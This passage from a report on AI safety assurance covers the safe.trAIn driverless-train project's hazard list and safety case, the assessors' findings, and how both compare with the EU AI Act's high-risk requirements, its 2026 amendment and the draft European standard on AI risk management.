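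The project did not settle the thresholds for its metrics. Weiß, Drabek and colleagues write in *safe.trAIn*, the final report of the Fraunhofer research institutes, that they could therefore judge the metrics' contribution to the safety case only qualitatively. They expected a quantitative assessment to become possible once someone derived thresholds or safety goals for a real system. So the yes-or-no check that distinguishes LAISC from an ordinary list of concerns was largely missing from its main trial. The Fraunhofer group also found no established way to decide how many metrics are enough to cover a property such as explainability.

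### What the project could and could not show

The project's list had 22 concerns. It dropped the degree of automation, data privacy and data poisoning from the 24 AIHM hazards, and added problems with integrating the AI into the rest of the software. Privacy has little to do with collisions, and the project had fixed the degree of automation from the start. Dropping data poisoning is harder to defend, because an attacker who corrupts the training data could make a train overlook people.

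Zeller and Schnitzer identified suitable methods for 17 of the concerns. Some are measurements, such as training curves for overfitting and disturbance tests for robustness. For concerns like poor data understanding, the evidence consists of reviews and documents. Engineers could find problems with operational data by running the AI in "shadow mode" on an ordinary train, where it makes predictions but controls nothing.

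A suitable method can still give unreliable results, as one of the project's metrics, Semantic Performance Discrepancy, shows. An existing AI model labels the pedestrians in test images by characteristics such as age and clothing, and an algorithm then searches for groups that the detector handles badly. Weiß and colleagues tried the metric on a public set of railway images and found the five weakest groups. But the labelling model, which did well on synthetic images, was clearly less reliable on real ones, especially for subtle features such as accessories and posture. Wrong labels could hide a real weakness or suggest one that does not exist.

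For four concerns, the project could not demonstrate that it had reduced the problem sufficiently:

- *Synthetic data.* Researchers can measure the gap between real and artificial images, but Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that showed convincingly that it was harmless.
- *Corner cases.* The project lacked a way to find the rare situations within the operating conditions, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data. Fraunhofer did develop a detector for unfamiliar objects, called PROWL.
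- *Uncertainty.* A train would need trustworthy confidence estimates while it is running. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address this.
- *Data drift.* Methods for spotting changes during operation exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

These gaps also affect some of the 17. For example, the robustness tests for the track detector use real images with simulated disturbances such as poor light. If the team cannot show that artificial images resemble real ones closely enough, a good result in simulated rain is weaker evidence that the detector will work in real rain. The case of data drift also differs from the power-grid study, where a plan for periodic checks was enough to count the hazard as handled.

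Zeller and Schnitzer dismissed the remaining concern, concept drift, as irrelevant because they assumed that the obstacles would not change much over time. For example, "a human will not evolve" during the lifetime of a regional train. This is convincing for recognising people, since an image that shows a person today will still show one in 30 years.

But the system must also determine when the train should brake, and the correct answer for the same image can change. For example, the operator might widen the danger zone beside the track after an accident, so that a person standing two metres from the rails, previously considered safe, now counts as a hazard. This is concept drift if a learned component makes the braking decision, whereas engineers can simply update the rule if ordinary software applies it. The argument therefore holds for a component that only recognises objects, but not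 for every design. New kinds of obstacle, such as delivery robots, would mostly count as data drift, which the project had not solved.

Because LAISC gives no probability of harm, even a complete set of passes would not show that the train meets its 1% target. The LAISC paper also concedes that breaking a concern into goals can lose information. Separate tests of a dirty lens and low sunlight, for instance, would miss their combined effect. LAISC partly allows for this by requiring a search for unknown weaknesses, but it has no procedure that guarantees a complete breakdown.

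### What the assessors concluded

VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025) shows that three German testing companies, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD, belonged to the consortium, so they were partners in the project as well as assessors. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* describes their work as a "conceptual assessment". The assessment started late because test data were missing, and the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project.

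Their reports are nevertheless frank. Röhrig found the obstacle detector's performance insufficient for its intended use and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. The weak points included the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the size and representativeness of the tests, and heatmaps of the network's attention that people could interpret differently. It was also unclear whether combining the components improved the system.

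TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* describes an assessment of a reduced safety case, confined mostly to AI issues. The system did not achieve the required detection range of 600 metres, and the evidence was less mature than is usual for conventional software. The project also had not examined whether its software tools were fit for purpose. Such checks matter more for AI, because the training tools produce the system's behaviour and their errors are hard to notice in the result.

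Both companies still thought the general approach was promising if carried out more thoroughly. Neither reports receiving a certificate or permission to operate the train. They also observe that assessing AI depends less on checking compliance with rules and more on the individual expert's opinion. A second assessor might therefore reach a different verdict on the same safety case, just as a different ε would change the verdict on detector A.

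The project produced two published specifications. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe the operational design domain. Experts from outside the project helped write the latter, which could help other teams with the first hazard on the AIHM list. A third specification would have set out how to choose metrics for safety-critical AI, but the partners dropped it because they lacked resources and gave other topics priority.

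### Use by other groups

All these trials involved Siemens, where the main authors worked, and its project partners. No independent group appears to have published an application of AIHM or LAISC. Thomas and Conrad, who were not part of the consortium, describe how the list of concerns guided the safety argument in safe.trAIn, but they do not try the list on a system of their own.

They recommend starting from the operating conditions instead. Engineers would divide these into many "micro" domains, such as a straight track in light rain at dusk, and check the training data and the detector's performance for each one. Because each domain can combine several conditions, this could catch some interactions that separate tests miss. Thomas and Conrad expect even well-tested components to fall short of what most safety-critical uses demand, so they would add different kinds of sensors and conventional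 software to catch the remaining errors.

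## How the hazards relate to the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act was still a European Commission proposal when Schnitzer and colleagues wrote their 2023 paper. It called for a risk management process for every system classed as high-risk. Schnitzer and colleagues offered AIHM as a practical way to run such a process, and argued that developers would have to address problems such as opaque models and heavy dependence on data to comply with future rules.

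The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its final wording differs in places from the proposal. For instance, AIHM uses the proposal's definition of an AI system as software, while the adopted text refers to a "machine-based system". Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements apply mainly to the provider, the company or other body that develops a system and markets it under its own name.

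The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and safety components in critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk AI. The power-grid fault detector would probably qualify, because its purpose is to prevent dangers such as wildfires. Articles 8 to 15 do not apply directly to the driverless train, because railways, like road vehicles, have their own safety legislation, listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into those laws.

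### What Article 9 requires of providers

Article 9 is the part of the Act closest to AIHM. It requires providers to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life, according to the text reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 9 Risk Management System*. The table compares Article 9's main duties with AIHM.

| Duty under Article 9 | Nearest part of AIHM | What the provider still has to add |
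|---|---|---|
| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Hazard identification | A link from each cause to the people it could harm |
| Estimate and evaluate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Risk assessment | Probability and severity of harm, and a search for misuse |
| Evaluate further risks that emerge from data collected after the system's release | Hazards of the monitoring stage | A way to feed reports from users back into the process |
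| Adopt targeted measures | Risk treatment | Little |
| Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Metrics and acceptance criteria | Little |
| Bring each remaining risk, and the overall remaining risk, to an acceptable level | Acceptance criteria | A judgement on all the risks together |

Misuse is the largest gap in AIHM's hazard list. For example, a manager might take a tool built to screen job applicants and use it to decide whom to dismiss. AIHM defines hazards in terms of the intended functionality, so a team could work through all 24 hazards without considering such misuse. Misuse appears in the list only as a possible result of poor transparency.

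AIHM can end with a hazard still intolerable, as long as additional safeguards follow. The Act instead requires a provider whose system still poses an unacceptable risk to reduce that risk further or give up the system.

Article 9 is narrower than AIHM in other respects. Unlike AIHM, it does not cover damage to a company's finances or reputation. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information (Springlex, *Article 9 Risk management system*).

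AIHM can therefore supply much of the procedure and documentation for Article 9, but following it does not establish that a system conforms to the Act, because the provider must also satisfy the other articles, such as those on human oversight and record-keeping. AIHM also has no special legal status. Only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, give providers a presumption of conformity once the EU has published their references in its Official Journal.

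### How the 2026 study counted the requirements

In September 2026, Schnitzer and seven coauthors examined which AI-specific causes of risk the Act's high-risk requirements address, rather than whether AIHM satisfies the Act. The Act does not list these causes, so the team had to extract them from its text.

They began with the smallest numbered units of Articles 8 to 15 and split any unit that contained several obligations, using "shall", "must" and "may" as markers. This gave 111 candidate requirements. They then removed:

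- four from Article 8, which only states that systems must meet the articles that follow;
- seven that use "may" and so grant permission rather than impose a duty;
- six addressed to the Commission, to the bodies that certify products or to parts of the Act itself;
- seven that merely introduce other requirements.

Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the remaining 87 requirements into three categories. A risk-related requirement directly addresses an AI-specific source of risk, such as unrepresentative training data. A process requirement obliges the provider to set up or run a procedure, and a documentation requirement obliges the provider to produce or disclose a document.

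The raters first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. For the full set, each rater could give a requirement a second category and stated a confidence level for each label. Low confidence counted as 0.33, medium as 0.66 and high as 1. The category with the highest total won:

score of a category = sum of the confidence weights of the raters who chose it

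This rule can overturn a simple majority. If three raters hesitantly call a requirement risk-related and the fourth confidently calls it a process duty, "risk-related" scores 0.99 and "process duty" scores 1.00, so the requirement is classified as a process duty. Schnitzer and coauthors do not report how often weighting by confidence changed a result.

| Article | Requirements | Risk-related | Process | Documentation |
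|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, transparency | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

Only 31% of the requirements are risk-related, but this is a share of clauses and doesn't measure importance or effort. Each item that Article 13 requires in the instructions for use, even the provider's contact details, can count as a separate requirement, while Article 15(1) covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in very few words.

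Schnitzer and coauthors infer from the zero for Article 9 that the Act deliberately leaves it to providers to identify specific risk sources. That is a sensible reading, but the zero follows largely from how they defined the categories. A general duty to find risks does not specify a particular source, so they count it as a process.

### How far the raters agreed

The authors measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The overall value was 0.69. Agreement was highest for documentation requirements (0.73), followed by process requirements (0.66) and risk-related requirements (0.61). The authors used a convention that classes agreement as "substantial" from 0.61 upwards, so the risk-related requirements, which matter most for the study, are at the bottom of that range.

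Agreement between individual pairs of raters went as low as 0.46, again for the risk-related category. The three weakest pairings in that category all involved the same rater, while the other three raters agreed with each other at 0.65 to 0.77. That rater may have misunderstood the category or noticed something in the law that the others missed, but the kappa values don't show which. The values may also be slightly too high, because the 87 requirements include the 21 that the raters had already discussed during practice.

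All four raters worked at the same institution, and Schnitzer and coauthors did not choose any of them for legal expertise. The authors acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, not that they have read the law correctly. They recommend repeating the exercise with lawyers and specialists from other fields.

### The 40 risk sources

When raters judged a requirement to be risk-related, they also labeled the source of risk they saw in it. They produced 107 labels for 44 requirements. Two researchers separately merged labels with the same meaning and kept only those they could trace to the legal text, then negotiated where they differed. This left 40 risk sources.

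The list therefore draws on 17 requirements beyond the 27 in the risk-related category. At least one rater saw a risk source in each of these 17, but the vote placed them outside that category. Poor traceability is on the list for this reason, although it comes from Article 12, which has no risk-related requirements in the final count.

Seventeen of the sources concern data and its management, 13 concern the interaction between people and AI, and 10 are technical or related to security. Like the 24 hazards, they vary in breadth. For example, "Vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" is one entry, and model poisoning, which is one such attack, is another. The longer list therefore doesn't mean that the Act covers more causes than AIHM.

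Schnitzer and coauthors conclude that the Act's risk-related requirements do not explicitly address explainability, changes in data distribution or emergent behaviour. Their conclusion about explainability seems to conflict with their list, which includes AI output that "lacks interpretability". They may mean that the Act requires outputs people can interpret but not insight into the model's inner workings, though they do not draw that distinction.

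### Comparing the two lists

Schnitzer and coauthors leave a formal comparison of the EU AI Act with their AI hazard list to future work. The table is this report's informal matching, and some entries could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Relationship | Examples |
|---|---|
| In both lists | Wrong labels, unrepresentative data, biased data, unsuitable data sources, data poisoning, lack of robustness, unsuitable hardware |
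| AIHM hazards without an explicit counterpart among the 40 | Over- and underfitting, use of test data in development, data drift, concept drift, poor confidence estimates, unrealistic synthetic data |
| Legal risk sources without an entry in AIHM | Automation bias, no stop function, no means of intervening, poorly trained supervisors, self-reinforcing feedback loops |

The two lists overlap most on data, where both deal with things engineers can inspect before training. AIHM covers how developers train and test a model in more detail, while the Act has more on the people who supervise it. For example, the Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A power grid operator with this bias might shut down a line after every alarm without looking at the signal. On a train, staff would need a way to halt the system safely, which none of the 24 hazards covers.

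Feedback loops are easy to miss with AIHM. If a bank's model rejects most applicants from one district, the bank never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Retraining on the bank's own records can preserve any error in those rejections. Checking the original data for bias would not reveal this, because the problem develops only once the model is in use.

Provisions outside Articles 8 to 15 partly fill some of the apparent gaps in the law. Article 3 defines validation data as a means of preventing overfitting and underfitting, among other things, and testing data as the basis for an independent evaluation. A provider who tuned a model on its test data would not have an independent evaluation. The study excluded the definitions, so its list omits both points.

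A provider must deal with the danger a hazard creates even if the Act does not name the hazard, because Article 9 covers all known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Schnitzer and coauthors therefore call their 40 sources a minimum. Overfitting is a standard topic in machine learning courses, so if an overfitted medical system overlooks sick patients, its provider could hardly claim that the failure was unforeseeable. Drift is just as well known, and the duty to evaluate data collected after release gives providers a further reason to look for it. AIHM is useful here because it prompts providers to consider risks that the Act does not name.

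### The 2026 amendment

The study reflects the law as it stood in May 2026 and gives August 2026 and August 2027 as the dates from which the high-risk requirements apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed both. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
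- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I.

The legislators' two main reasons were that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

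The amendment also affects the list of 40 sources. Three of them, which concern the leakage and misuse of sensitive information and unauthorised access to it, came from Article 10(5). The European Union deleted that paragraph and moved its conditions to a new Article 4a. Article 10 still refers to those conditions, but anyone who applied the study's method to the amended Articles 8 to 15 would no longer find their text there.

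Machinery also moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Machinery law must incorporate corresponding AI requirements by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission may limit individual requirements where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection. Article 9(10) permits companies to include AI risks in their existing risk management, and the Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this by 1 August 2027.

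In a recital, the legislators list the risks they believe the high-risk requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. All except unpredictable behaviour have a clear counterpart among the 40 sources. Either the legislators took a broader view of the requirements than the raters did, or they treated poor robustness and unpredictability as much the same problem.

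### The draft standard on AI risk management

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others, including the one on risk management, were still in development.

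The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2024) reported that the standards bodies' AI committee declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of the specific European context. The committee's draft, prEN 18228, appeared in May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), collected comments until 9 July, and the German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue page, *AI Risk Management*, lists 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. On that schedule, the standard would be published about eight months before the first deadline for high-risk systems.

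CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is not yet a European Standard and may change. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Providers who follow it will therefore have to choose that level themselves, a difficulty the railway engineers also faced when choosing a threshold for their track detector.

The draft also returns to Guide 51's meaning of "hazard", a potential source of harm. The definitions that iTeh Standards reproduces extend harm to interference with fundamental rights, which covers unlawful discrimination by a recruitment tool even if nobody is physically injured. The draft separates a hazard from its possible causes, which include vulnerabilities. On that reading, wrong labels would usually be a cause, and the hazard might be a detector that overlooks people.

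A team that already uses AIHM could keep its list as a tool for finding causes. To follow the draft standard, it would have to connect each cause to a hazardous situation and a harm, estimate the risk before deciding whether to accept it, and judge the overall remaining risk. It would also have to rename its columns, because an auditor working from the standard would expect "hazard" to mean something else.
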